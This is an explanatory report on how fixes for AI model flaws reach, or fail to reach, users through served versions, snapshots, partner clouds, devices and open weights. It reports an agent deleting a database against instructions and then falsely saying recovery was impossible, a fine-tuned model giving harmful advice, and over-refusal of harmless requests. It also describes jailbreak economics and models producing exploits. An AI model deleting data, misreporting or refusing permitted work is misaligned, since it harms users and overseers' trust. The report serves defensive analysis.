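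The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has measured how long experts take to defeat whole sets of safeguards. In December 2025 it compared two models released six months apart, and its testers needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one. The institute had still found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and the effort varied widely between models and between kinds of harmful request. A determined group can spend seven hours on an attack, but many casual attackers would give up, and the extra time gives the provider more opportunities to detect the attack.

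### A hundred attempts

Even a very good filter will probably fail if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose it stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that all 100 attempts fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The attacker reaches an even chance of success after 69 attempts. If the provider improves the filter to stop 99.9% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has only about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, but one who makes 700 again has about an even chance.

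Real attempts are not independent. A person who submits the same kind of request 100 times may fail 100 times for the same reason. If 1% of attackers have a method that always works and the other 99% have one that never does, the filter still stops 99% of attempts, but a randomly chosen attacker who makes 100 attempts has only a 1% chance of success.

But attackers also learn about the filter from each refusal, so the hundredth attempt may have a better chance than the first, and the total chance of success can exceed 63%. Once an attack works, the attacker can reuse or publish it, so the first success may matter much more than a success rate of one in 100 suggests.

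Providers can limit the number of attempts by banning accounts. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds and b the chance that a failed attempt leads to a ban. If the attacker keeps trying until he succeeds or loses the account, his chance of success is

s / (s + (1 − s) × b)

With s at 1% and b at 20%, this comes to about 4.8%, far below 63%. But if he can open 20 accounts one after another, his chance returns to about 63%. The bans make him open a new account roughly every five attempts, which deters him only if accounts are expensive or hard to get. A provider can make them so by checking identities or payment details, or by linking new accounts to old ones, although some honest customers will resent or fail the checks.

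Monitoring also limits how much an attacker can do with a working jailbreak. If the provider reviews suspicious conversations daily, the attacker may have a day to use it before the provider updates the classifier. That could be enough for one dangerous answer, but probably not for a project that requires weeks of help.

### What else an update changes

An update meant to improve a model can make it worse at something else. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared OpenAI's March and June versions of GPT-4. Asked whether numbers were prime, the March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%.

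Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University noticed that all the numbers in the test were prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither seemed able to work out the answer. The score fell because the update had changed the model's usual answer, not because the model had lost mathematical ability.

A change in how a model formats its answers can still cause trouble for customers. Chen and his colleagues also found that the share of GPT-4's programming answers that would run without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the new version put extra formatting marks around its code. Any customer whose software ran the answers directly would have had to change that software.

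Unlearning can do more general damage. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, a standard method reduced a model's score on a broad exam of general knowledge from 65.1% to 52.8%, while their best combination reduced it only to 64.7%. Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also have strange effects on unrelated behavior. Experiments by He and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that training a model on insecure code makes it give harmful answers to ordinary questions. When a user wrote that he was bored, one such model suggested trying expired medicines. A developer would be unlikely to check for this after updating a model's programming skills.

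Over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests, is a more familiar side effect, but it doesn't have to get much worse with each repair. Peng and colleagues adjusted their best classifier to refuse about as many harmless requests as before, and the actual increase was small. But they used harmless conversations from the same collection for training and testing, which probably made the increase look smaller. In Anthropic's early 2025 tests, refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.38 percentage points. At that rate, a service that handles 100 million harmless requests a day would refuse 380,000 more of them.

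An update can also undo an earlier repair. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that fine-tuning on harmless data can bring back material that a model had unlearned. A provider that regularly retrains its model could therefore revive an old flaw by accident. Software makers face the same risk when they rewrite old code, so they rerun a test for each past flaw before every release. An AI company can do this too, but its tests cover only the prompts it has saved.

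If an old flaw returns, the provider may not have to redo the repair from scratch. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) found in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* that further training weakened the effect of their unlearning method, as it had with other methods. But they could often save the change they had made to the weights and reapply it to the retrained model with little computation. A provider could do this after each round of training, before releasing the new version.

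## Which copies does a central fix miss?

A provider that has repaired a model can move everyone in its own chat app to the new version within a day or so, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. But some businesses ask for a version that never changes or reach the model through another company's cloud, and some copies run on phones, laptops and customers' own servers. A fix can take months longer to reach these users.

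### Versions that stay the same

A snapshot is a fixed, dated version of a served model that customers can keep using after newer versions appear. The name gpt-4o-2024-08-06, for example, refers to GPT-4o as it was on 6 August 2024. A developer who puts this name in a request gets the same weights every time.

Businesses want this stability because they build software around a model's behavior. An insurer that uses a model to sort claims may have tested it on thousands of old cases and written code that relies on a particular answer format. A small change, such as the extra formatting marks GPT-4 began adding to its code in 2023, could stop the system. A snapshot also protects customers from bad updates. A company that stayed on the August 2024 snapshot never received the flattering version of April 2025.

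It also leaves old flaws in place until the customer switches or the provider retires the snapshot. The dates below come from OpenAI, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and Google's *Gemini deprecations*, and apply to each company's own API.

| Model | Snapshot or release date | Retirement date | Time in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
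| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 June 2025 | 16 October 2026 at the earliest, as of June 2026 | At least 16 months |

Preview versions have much shorter lives. Google shut down its preview of Gemini 3 Pro after less than four months.

Providers also promise customers notice before shutting down a model. Anthropic gives at least 60 days. OpenAI's policy is at least six months for its main models, although it announced the end of the remaining GPT-4o snapshots only three months ahead. OpenAI makes an exception for safety, so it could withdraw a dangerous snapshot much sooner. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date.

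Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* classes Fable 5 as a legacy model, since Fable 5.1 has replaced it, and gives 9 June 2027 as the earliest retirement date. By Anthropic's definition, a legacy model receives no more updates, so if somebody found a flaw in Fable 5's weights today, customers would probably have to move to a newer model to avoid it.

A model can also disappear from a chat app but remain in the API. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu on 13 February 2026, when it accounted for about 0.1% of daily traffic, according to *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Models in February 2026* (2026). Developers could keep using it for another 11 months. OpenAI also planned to remove GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT in October 2026. In November, its list of upcoming API shutdowns included a preview version of GPT-5.5 for cybersecurity work but not the main model. If OpenAI gives its usual six months'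 notice, developers will have GPT-5.5 until at least May 2027.

### What can reach an old snapshot

New safety classifiers, closer monitoring and account bans take effect for every customer of the provider's own API, whichever version they have chosen.

New weights can't fix an API snapshot, because they would make it a different model. A new system prompt in ChatGPT doesn't affect snapshots either, since developers who use the API write their own system prompts. OpenAI's first two repairs to GPT-4o's flattery were a new prompt and a return to earlier weights, and neither kind of repair changes API snapshots.

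Old snapshots are therefore better protected against misuse than against other flaws. A classifier can look for requests about nerve agents, but one that catches flattery or slightly careless code is much harder to build, because there is no particular kind of request to block. Even a successful filter weakens the promise that a snapshot will behave the same way over time. The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 flags more harmless coding requests, so a customer's program could stop working properly even though the model's weights had not changed.

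The share of users still on an old version matters less for misuse than for other flaws. If 99.9% of traffic has moved to a repaired model, a flaw that harms users can affect only one request in 1,000. But an attacker can choose the old version by changing one line of his program. This is less worrying when the old model is much weaker than the new one, as GPT-4o is, because breaking its safeguards gains him less. It is a bigger problem when two versions are close in ability and the provider has repaired only the newer one.

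### Partner clouds

Many companies get their AI models from the cloud company that already runs their other software. Amazon Web Services sells access to models from many developers through its Bedrock service. Anthropic's model retirement dates don't apply on Bedrock, or to the version of Claude that Google manages on its own cloud, because Amazon and Google set their own schedules.

AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* gives the dates for Bedrock. For each model, the table compares Anthropic's retirement date with the date the last of the listed Bedrock regions is due to drop it.

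| Model | Retired by Anthropic | Last listed date on Bedrock | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 21 July 2025 | 27 November 2026 | 494 days |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28 October 2025 | 13 November 2026 | 381 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19 February 2026 | 13 November 2026 | 267 days |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2026 | 8 January 2027 | 156 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 November 2026 | 8 April 2027 | 129 days |

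These figures are the longest delays, and for the oldest models they apply only in a few regions, such as Canada and Mumbai. They also measure how long an old model stays available, which is an upper limit on how long a flaw in its weights can last there. Customers can switch earlier, and AWS pushes them to. Once AWS marks a model as legacy, new customers can't use it, existing customers may lose access after 15 days without activity, and the price may rise. The ban on new customers makes it harder for an attacker to seek out an old version.

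AWS doesn't move anyone to a newer model automatically. On the old model's end date, requests to it fail unless the customer has a private arrangement with the provider. Microsoft, by contrast, began automatically upgrading standard GPT-4o deployments on its cloud on 9 March 2026, three weeks before they were due to retire, but gave other types of deployment until 1 October, according to Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*.

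Customers may find it hard to tell which schedule applies to them. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user notes that one Google service listed a retirement date of 20 October 2026 for the model, while another listed none. The user asks whether this is a mistake or a difference in policy.

A fix can also take longer to reach some partners' clouds, as Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 did. That delay exposed nobody because the model was switched off in the meantime. If it had still been running, customers of those clouds would have had the old safeguards for longer.

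The gap may shrink. AWS's *Model lifecycle*, which covers models launched on Bedrock since 7 September 2026, allows 45 days' notice for some models, though most still get six months. OpenAI's retirement terms, including the safety exception, apply to GPT-6.1 Sol on Bedrock.

### Phones, laptops and customers' own servers

Apple, Google and Microsoft put small language models on people's devices, where they summarise messages or suggest replies without an internet connection. Apple's comes with the operating system, and Microsoft sends new versions of its Phi Silica model to laptops through Windows Update. These models are installed software with an automatic updater. If their updates spread like the silent updates that Nappa and colleagues studied, half the devices would have a fix after about four weeks, and a few would take more than a year. A device that is too old for the new operating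 system might never get the fix.

The maker also can't screen requests on its own servers if the device answers them offline. Any filter has to run on the device and be updated there too. However, the models are small enough to fit on a phone, so they are much less useful to an attacker than the largest served models.

Some organisations run a commercial model on their own servers because the law or their own rules forbid them to send data elsewhere. Google sells a version of Gemini for servers with no internet connection. The provider can prepare a fix, but the customer's staff have to bring it in, test it and install it. They have the same reasons to delay as owners of any other important software. The provider also can't see how people use the model, so it may not learn about a flaw that appears only on those servers.

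### A patch of 4.71 megabytes

Size is one obstacle to updating these copies. A model with seven billion weights takes up about 13 gigabytes, and a customer with a slow connection or many devices may not want to download it again for every fix. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) proposes sending a much smaller file, called a policy patch.

The method resembles adding a system prompt written in numbers instead of words. A language model turns each token, a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers before processing it, and in Meta's Llama 2 7B each list has 4,096 numbers. The patch consists of 50 invented tokens, or 204,800 numbers, which the customer's software places before every request. That is about 0.003% of the number of weights in the model, and the file is 4.71 megabytes.

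Training finds numbers that make safe answers more likely. The developer first collects answers from a safer model, called the reference model, and then chooses the patch P that minimises

L(P) = −Σ log p(y | [P; x]; θ)

where x is a prompt, y is the reference model's answer, and p is the probability that the old model gives this answer when the patch comes before the prompt. The old model's weights, θ, stay as they are. In a second stage, the developer shows the patched model pairs of answers, a safe one from the reference model and an unsafe one from the old model, and adjusts the patch to favour the safe one. For Llama 2, the training took about 1.7 hours on a graphics processor, compared with about 96 for the reference model.

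Arif and colleagues tested patches against toxic language, gender bias and harmful requests. For toxic language, they gave each model prompts that tend to provoke it and counted how many produced at least one toxic reply in 25 tries. For harmful requests, they counted how many of 320 got an unsafe answer. They also tried adding a plain written instruction, such as "Generate safe responses."

| | Original model | Written instruction | Policy patch | Reference model |
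|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic replies, Llama 2 7B | 99.2% | 83.1% | 12.5% | 46.7% |
| Toxic replies, Llama 3 8B | 98.3% | 89.1% | 45.8% | 35.8% |
| Harmful requests, Llama 3 8B | 68.0% | 28.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, Mistral 7B | 70.0% | 57.4% | 0% | 0% |

A patch against gender bias cut the share of Llama 2 7B's sentences containing words such as "he" or "she" from 29% to 1%. The patch against harmful requests stopped three types of jailbreak that had always worked on the original models. General knowledge barely declined in the two Llama models with the toxicity patch, but the score of a third model, Aya 23, fell from 49.4% to 44.0% on a broad exam.

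The zeros need some caution because a model that refused everything would also score 0% on harmful requests, and Arif and colleagues don't report how often the patched models refused harmless ones. Some of their examples suggest that a patch can make a model monotonous. A model with a patch against gender bias completed sentences about a friend who likes grey and a friend who likes collecting in almost the same words, describing someone "very social and outgoing".

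Fixing a second flaw can also undo the fix for the first. In another test on Llama 2, 43% of prompts still produced toxic replies after a patch trained only against toxicity. When the researchers trained the same patch further against bias and then harmful requests, the figure rose back to 85%. It was 93% when they added a separate patch for each flaw, and 99% when they averaged three patches. Software makers would find it hard to work this way, since they may release dozens of patches for one program. The method also requires a safer model to copy from, and the experiments used open models with at most 13 billion weights.

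Policy patches could help a customer who wants the fix but can't easily replace the model. They could also help a provider repair an old snapshot without changing its weights, though customers who chose the snapshot for its stability might object. But an owner who doesn't want the fix can leave the patch out.

### The software around the model

Even a perfectly repaired model depends on ordinary software that somebody has to update, such as the program that loads its weights and answers requests. An agent, meaning a model that acts on a user's behalf, also needs tools to open files or send email, and connectors to other services. Much of this software runs on customers' machines, sometimes even when the model is served centrally.

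Ollama, a popular free program for running open-weight models, had a flaw that let an attacker take over the server. Its developers released a fix in May 2024, a few days after the security company Wiz reported the problem. About a month later, Wiz found more than 1,000 Ollama servers open to the internet, many of them still running a vulnerable version. In January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported about 175,000 exposed Ollama servers in 130 countries, nearly half of them set up to let the model use tools. They counted servers over 293 days, so fewer were online at any one time, and an exposed server isn't necessarily an unpatched one. Still, anyone who finds a new flaw in Ollama has many servers to try it on.

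A central fix also misses connectors installed on users' computers, which link AI apps to outside tools. In July 2025 the security company JFrog reported a flaw in one of them, mcp-remote. If a user connected to a malicious server, the server could run commands on the user's computer. People had downloaded mcp-remote more than 437,000 times. The developer fixed the flaw, but each user had to install the new version, and the company that served the model could not do it for them.

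Attackers already exploit such flaws. In May 2025 CISA added a flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI agents, to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, five weeks after a fixed version came out. Owners may be slow to patch these programs because many count as development tools, which have the worst patching record of any category in Tenable's figures.

### What a repair leaves behind

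Repairing a model improves its later answers but doesn't change the ones people have already saved or used. This matters most for code. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce and colleagues had GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, write 1,689 programs for tasks where security mistakes are easy to make. About 40% had a security flaw. When other researchers repeated part of the experiment two years later with a newer Copilot, the share of flawed Python programs had dropped from about 37% to 27%. The newer version did not change code that programmers had already accepted from the older one.

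Suppose a coding model writes 100,000 programs a day and leaves a certain flaw in 1% of them. If the provider notices after 30 days and repairs the model within the hour, 30,000 flawed programs remain. Each has its own owner, who must find and fix the flaw. If owners did this as quickly as they patch known exploited flaws, about 2,700 programs would still have the flaw a year later. They would probably be slower, because nobody announces a flaw in a program that only one company uses. If the provider has kept records, it could help by searching them and warning customers.

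An AI agent's actions can be harder to reverse than its code. In July 2025 an agent on the programming platform Replit deleted a company's live database, although the user had told it to make no changes. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced new protections, including separate test and live databases. These could prevent a repeat, but they did not restore the user's data. He recovered it from a backup, even though the agent had told him that this was impossible. A backup would not recover a payment to a fraudster or an email containing private data.

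Stolen weights are the most lasting problem, because the provider can neither update a thief's copy nor switch it off. The thief can run the model on his own servers without the provider's classifiers. Weights can also leak from copies outside the provider's control. In January 2024 a model called Miqu appeared on Hugging Face, and the French company Mistral confirmed that it was an older Mistral model leaked by an employee of an early customer. A retired model can still be stolen if the provider keeps its weights. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models, partly because it hopes to make them available again.

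### Who can update each copy

In this table, the delays for snapshots and partner clouds come from the published schedules. The delay for phones and laptops is an estimate based on ordinary software with silent updates, and the delay for serving programs and connectors is Verizon's median for known exploited flaws.

| Type of copy | Who can update it | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Model in the provider's own app | The provider | Hours to weeks once a fix exists |
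| API snapshot, filters around it | The provider | Hours to weeks |
| API snapshot, weights | Nobody; the customer has to switch models | Until the customer switches, or until retirement 12 to 29 months after release |
| Old model on a partner's cloud | The cloud company for filters; the customer has to switch for new weights | Up to 4 to 16 months beyond the provider's own retirement date |
| Model on a phone or laptop | The maker, if the device accepts updates | About 4 weeks for half of devices; never for some |
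| Model on a customer's own servers | The customer, with a fix from the provider | Weeks to years |
| Serving programs and connectors | Whoever runs them | 43 days for the median organisation to patch its last copy; never for some |
| Code the model has already written | The owner of the code | Until someone finds the flaw and fixes it |
| Stolen weights | Only whoever holds the copy | Probably never |

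## What can be done about a flaw in a model whose weights are public?

Once other people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't change or delete their copies. The most effective measures against misuse are therefore those the developer takes before release.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), explains why nobody can undo the release of a model's weights. A site such as Hugging Face can delete the model's page, which stops many casual users, but more determined people can get the model from anyone who has saved a copy or uploaded it elsewhere. Companies that have built the model into their products inherit its flaws, such as a weakness to jailbreaks, and the developer can't guarantee that any of them will adopt a corrected version.

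Inherited flaws can be as hard to remove as Log4j was from the software that contained it. Suppose a company trains an open model to answer customers' questions and sells the result to 200 shops. When the original developer publishes a corrected model, the company has to repeat its training on the new version, retest the product and get it to every shop. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that open models are often altered several times, sometimes in different countries, which also makes it hard to establish who is responsible for a fault.

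### The comparison with open-source software

Supporters of open AI models often compare them to open-source software, whose code anyone can read. They argue that if enough people look at the code, somebody will notice every bug. Zingg and colleagues think this works fairly well for popular software but doubt that it carries over to language models. Finding a bug protects people only if somebody can fix it and get the fix to the machines at risk, and the researchers see problems with both steps.

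Open models have no update channel as well established as those for ordinary software, and many people have altered their copies. Suppose a hospital has trained an open model further on its own medical notes. Call the original weights W and the change that the hospital's training made H, so that its copy is W + H. The developer then publishes corrected weights, W + C. If the hospital installs them, it loses H and has to repeat its training. It could instead add the correction to its own copy and get

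W + H + C

But the developer tested the correction C only on the original model. On the hospital's copy, C might fail to remove the flaw or might spoil what the hospital's training had achieved.

This obstacle may shrink if developers adopt McKinney and colleagues' reusable unlearning changes or Arif and colleagues' small policy patches. But neither method helps much if the repair is unreliable, as many attempts at unlearning have been.

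Better patches would also not stop an attacker who wants to keep the flaw, and he can switch off any filter that the developer publishes with the model. Zingg and colleagues therefore conclude that openness currently favours attackers over defenders. Both can search the weights for weaknesses, but a repair is expensive for the developer and does not change the attacker's copy. They add that finding a way around a model's safeguards depends mainly on how much computing power someone is willing to use, and that attackers may use more because they benefit directly.

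This argument is much weaker for flaws that harm users, because most owners would want the corrected version. Such a flaw would probably persist much as flaws in ordinary software do.

Many users of open models pay a hosting company to run the model instead of holding a copy themselves. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested the open models Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7 through the hosting companies Fireworks and Together, for example. A host can replace the model or add a filter for all its customers at once. If a few large hosts quickly adopted a corrected model, it could reach a good share of honest users within days. But the hosts would have to choose to do so, and some customers would ask them to keep the old version.

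A corrected version has some value even against misuse, because a person who tries a harmful request on a whim will probably use whichever version he finds first.

### Two attempts to take a model back

Meta announced its first LLaMA model on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights only to researchers who applied for them. On 3 March, someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people download a file from one another's computers, so Meta couldn't stop the downloads by shutting down a single server.

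Meta sent takedown notices for LLaMA to sites including GitHub and Hugging Face, and some pages disappeared. By then programmers were already building on the model. On 10 March Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that could run the smallest version on a laptop. The weights kept circulating, and versions converted by users stayed on Hugging Face long afterwards. Meta was trying to control who had the model, not to remove a flaw, but a company recalling a dangerous model would have faced the same difficulty.

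The New York company Runway published the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face in October 2022. In December 2023 David Thiel, a researcher at Stanford University, reported that the collection of image links used to train the model included links to pictures of child sexual abuse. He also identified this version as the most popular model for generating explicit images. IEEE Spectrum reported that it had been particularly implicated in producing abuse images, and that both Hugging Face and Civitai, another site for sharing models, had hosted it.

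The organisation behind the image collection removed the links in August 2024. The removal could improve only models trained later. Thiel said the next step was to withdraw the models that could still produce such images. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Runway took Stable Diffusion 1.5 off Hugging Face that same week, on 29 August. The company called this a planned retirement of research models it no longer actively maintained.

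Other users soon made the model available again. A community account on Hugging Face hosts a copy that it last changed on 7 September 2024, nine days after Runway removed the original. Another user's upload on the site, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, has a note saying it is an archive of the version Runway took down.

Removing the official copy can also create a risk, because anyone who still wants the model has to get it from an unofficial source. Zingg and colleagues warn that an attacker can add harmful behaviour to a well-known model and offer it under the original name. Users can detect such tampering by comparing the file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents, with that of the original. But they need a trustworthy record of the original hash, and many won't think to check.

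In 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models that imitate real people, which some users had used to make sexual images without the subjects' consent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

Withdrawing the model can still be worthwhile. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that stopping downloads slows the spread of a harmful model, and that the developer can make its use decline faster by offering a safer replacement. This should work well for people who want a good image generator, but those who want images that the new version refuses to make have a reason to look for the old one.

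### How long people keep downloading old models

In November 2025, more than three years after the release of Stable Diffusion 1.5, Hugging Face listed 2.36 million downloads for the community copy of the model. The site's listings normally count only the previous month's downloads. A related model for editing parts of pictures had another 476,000. GPT-2, whose largest version OpenAI released in 2019, was still getting millions of downloads a month in 2025.

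Newer models spread quickly too. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) looked at the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025. Five were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. The other five were either older or not advanced general-purpose models, so the ranking does not show how many users stay with an old model after a better one appears.

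Download counts are a poor measure of use. A server that fetches the model every time it starts may add hundreds of downloads a month, while a person who saved a copy in 2022 and has used it daily since adds none. Because the counts record new downloads instead of the copies still in use, nobody can use them to draw a survival curve for an open model like the one Qualys drew for software flaws. The counts do show that demand for a model can continue for years after its developer has abandoned it.

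### What a developer can do before release

#### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If a model never learned how to make a pathogen more dangerous, an attacker can't recover that knowledge by removing its safeguards. Developers can try to keep a model from learning it by filtering the training data. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute and researchers from the nonprofit EleutherAI and the University of Oxford removed material about biological threats before training, then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning. The institute reports that filtering was more than ten times as effective at resisting this fine-tuning as defences that developers add after training, and that the model lost little general ability.

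Filtering also took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model. But according to *Open Technical Problems*, the filter removed many harmless documents. A model trained on the filtered data could still answer questions about biological threats if the user put a relevant textbook or scientific paper in the prompt. An attacker could therefore make up for some of the missing knowledge by connecting the model to a search engine, although a model without that knowledge may be worse at finding and judging the right papers.

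The results of filtering training data have varied with the subject and the method. Researchers who tried it with OpenAI's gpt-oss found it ineffective. Filtering seems to work best when developers remove a whole field of science or engineering, and less well against narrow scientific topics or tendencies such as toxic language. It may be especially difficult for cybersecurity, because a model learns to attack and defend programs from much the same material. A developer who discovers after training that the filter missed something may have to retrain the model from scratch, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for the largest models.

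#### Making the model resist tampering

Developers can also train a finished model to resist later changes. In one approach, they repeatedly simulate an attacker's fine-tuning and adjust the weights to make it less effective. The inventors of such defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a survey of the field, found that the best defences last only several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them. One step usually uses several examples, so the gap is smaller than it looks. Still, defences do better when their inventors choose the attacks, and the longest-lasting defences tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

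Even a large improvement might also not deter anyone. Thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. If a defence made a $50 attack ten times as expensive, the attacker would pay $500. Finding suitable training examples might be a bigger obstacle than the computing cost, but nobody has measured this well.

#### Testing altered copies

Ordinary safety tests measure how a model behaves as its developer made it. An attacker will alter the model first, so the developer needs to test altered versions too. Testers fine-tune a copy to be as harmful as they can make it, then measure what it can do. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss and reported that the altered versions did not reach its threshold for high-risk capabilities. As of March 2026, according to *Open Technical Problems*, there was no other leading open-weight model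 whose developer was known to have reported such a test before release.

Testing before release can only cover the alterations that the testers think of. An attacker can change the training examples, the training method or the number of training steps. An attacker can also merge the model with another one, delete some of its weights or connect it to new tools. Better ways to alter the model may appear after release, when the developer can no longer act on test results.

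A developer then has to decide how much added danger is acceptable. One common standard is marginal risk, the increase in danger compared with what people can already do using existing models and other technology. The standard avoids blaming a new model for information that anyone can find in a library, but small increases can accumulate. If each of ten releases raised the risk by 5% over the level left by the previous one, the total would rise by

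1.05¹⁰ − 1 ≈ 63%

although no single release would look alarming.

#### Releasing in stages

A developer can first give the model to a small group of testers, then serve it to the public from its own servers, and publish the weights only later. Users may find many of the flaws while the model is on the developer's servers, where the developer can still fix them for everyone. If users find half of a model's serious flaws in its first six months, a six-month delay would keep those flaws out of the published weights, provided the repairs work.

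LLaMA was a kind of staged release too. Meta began by giving the weights to selected researchers, and they leaked during that first stage. Serving the model without handing over the weights avoids this, but it prevents outside researchers from examining or altering the model. Developers have looked for options in between, such as split deployment, in which the user's computer runs part of the model and the developer's server runs the rest. The two have to communicate for every word or so of an answer, which makes the model slower, and attackers can sometimes reconstruct the server's part if it's small. Another option is to publish the model in encrypted form, but current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, thousands of times fewer than the largest open models have.

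Özcan and colleagues propose requiring developers to demonstrate greater safety the more openly they release a model. They acknowledge that developers currently share no standard for this, and that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Licences offer little protection because developers can seldom enforce them. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its open models, for instance, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used one anyway.

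### How long a central fix helps against misuse

When a provider fixes a misuse flaw in a centrally served model, attackers can wait for an open model with the same abilities and strip out its safeguards. The value of the fix therefore depends on how far open models lag behind the best centrally served ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag at four months.

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score for each model. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not clearly better. The lag was the time between the two dates. Because the scores are uncertain, an open model could count as having caught up even if its estimated score was slightly lower. When the researchers required a strictly higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

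Let L be the lag and f the time from the served model's release to the fix, both in months. The fix then keeps the dangerous ability away from attackers for

L − f

If L is 4 and the provider fixes the flaw after two weeks, attackers can exploit the served model for those two weeks. For about the next three and a half months, they can't get the ability from either kind of model. After the fourth month, they can download a model that has it.

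The calculation assumes that the fix works and reaches every served copy, including old snapshots and partner clouds, and that attackers did not get everything they needed in the first two weeks. Attackers must also be able to afford to buy or rent hardware to run the open model, and that model must have the harmful ability in question. If its developer filtered the training data well, attackers may have to wait for a different model.

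Somebody also has to keep publishing strong open models. Meta published the weights of its Llama models but not those of Muse Spark, which it released in April 2026. Chinese companies such as Z.ai and Moonshot still publish theirs, but if they stopped, the lag would grow.

Open models' average lag in general ability may differ from their lag in a specific dangerous skill, such as hacking. The UK AI Security Institute compared models on hacking tasks in July 2026. The best open model it tested, GLM-5.2 from June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February on narrow tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November on longer attacks against simulated networks. That is a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier open models. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also judged GLM-5.2 much weaker at hacking than the strongest closed American models.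 In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

| What the estimate measures | Lag | Time gained by a fix after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months | 2.5 months |
| General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months | 3.5 months |
| The same, with the stricter test | 6 months | 5.5 months |
| Hacking tasks, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | 3.5 to 6.5 months |
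| Hacking tasks, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | 5.5 to 6.5 months |

The true lag could be longer than all of these estimates. Open models tend to do worse on tests that their developers have not seen, and the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. By that estimate, Epoch AI's four-month lag would be nearly eight months. The comparison may also omit the most capable closed models, because companies do not release all of them.

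Uncertainty about the lag matters more here than how quickly the provider repairs the flaw. Fixing it in two days instead of two weeks would gain only 12 days, although those days would be valuable if attackers were already exploiting the flaw.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and restored access to it with a new classifier on 1 July. If open models trail by six to seven months in hacking, a comparable open model should appear between early December and early January, so the classifier would be useful for roughly five to six months. The wait could be longer, because the UK AI Security Institute considered an earlier Mythos model one of the largest advances it had seen. Blocking the specific bypass that Amazon reported may have had no benefit, because in Anthropic's tests an open-weight model could already produce the same output.

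#### Using the delay

A few months can be enough to protect many of the likely targets. Suppose a served model, on its release, helps software makers find and patch a set of flaws, and attackers get an open-weight model that can find the same flaws three and a half months later. If owners installed the patches at the rate shown by the 2025 survival curve, about a fifth of the copies would still be unpatched by then. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to the organisations in Project Glasswing first for a similar reason.

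Attackers can already use open models to exploit delays in delivering patches. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can see a security fix before Mozilla sends the update to users. An Epoch AI report published on 29 October 2026 described how GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases. Each attack cost about $1,000 to produce and required only one click from the victim. Nobody can withdraw GLM-5.3, but Mozilla could reduce this danger by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

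Some protections work whichever model an attacker has used. Bengio and colleagues mention companies that make DNA to order, which can check each order for dangerous sequences. Even if a model gives someone a complete recipe for a virus, that person still needs the materials. There is little evidence on how well such measures would work against attackers helped by AI.

### What people gain from holding the weights

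Much of what researchers know about the flaws of language models comes from models whose weights they could download. Deeb and Roger, for example, could test unlearning as strictly as they did because they could retrain Meta's Llama 3 themselves. The release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 also let independent researchers study the inside of a model close to the leading ones.

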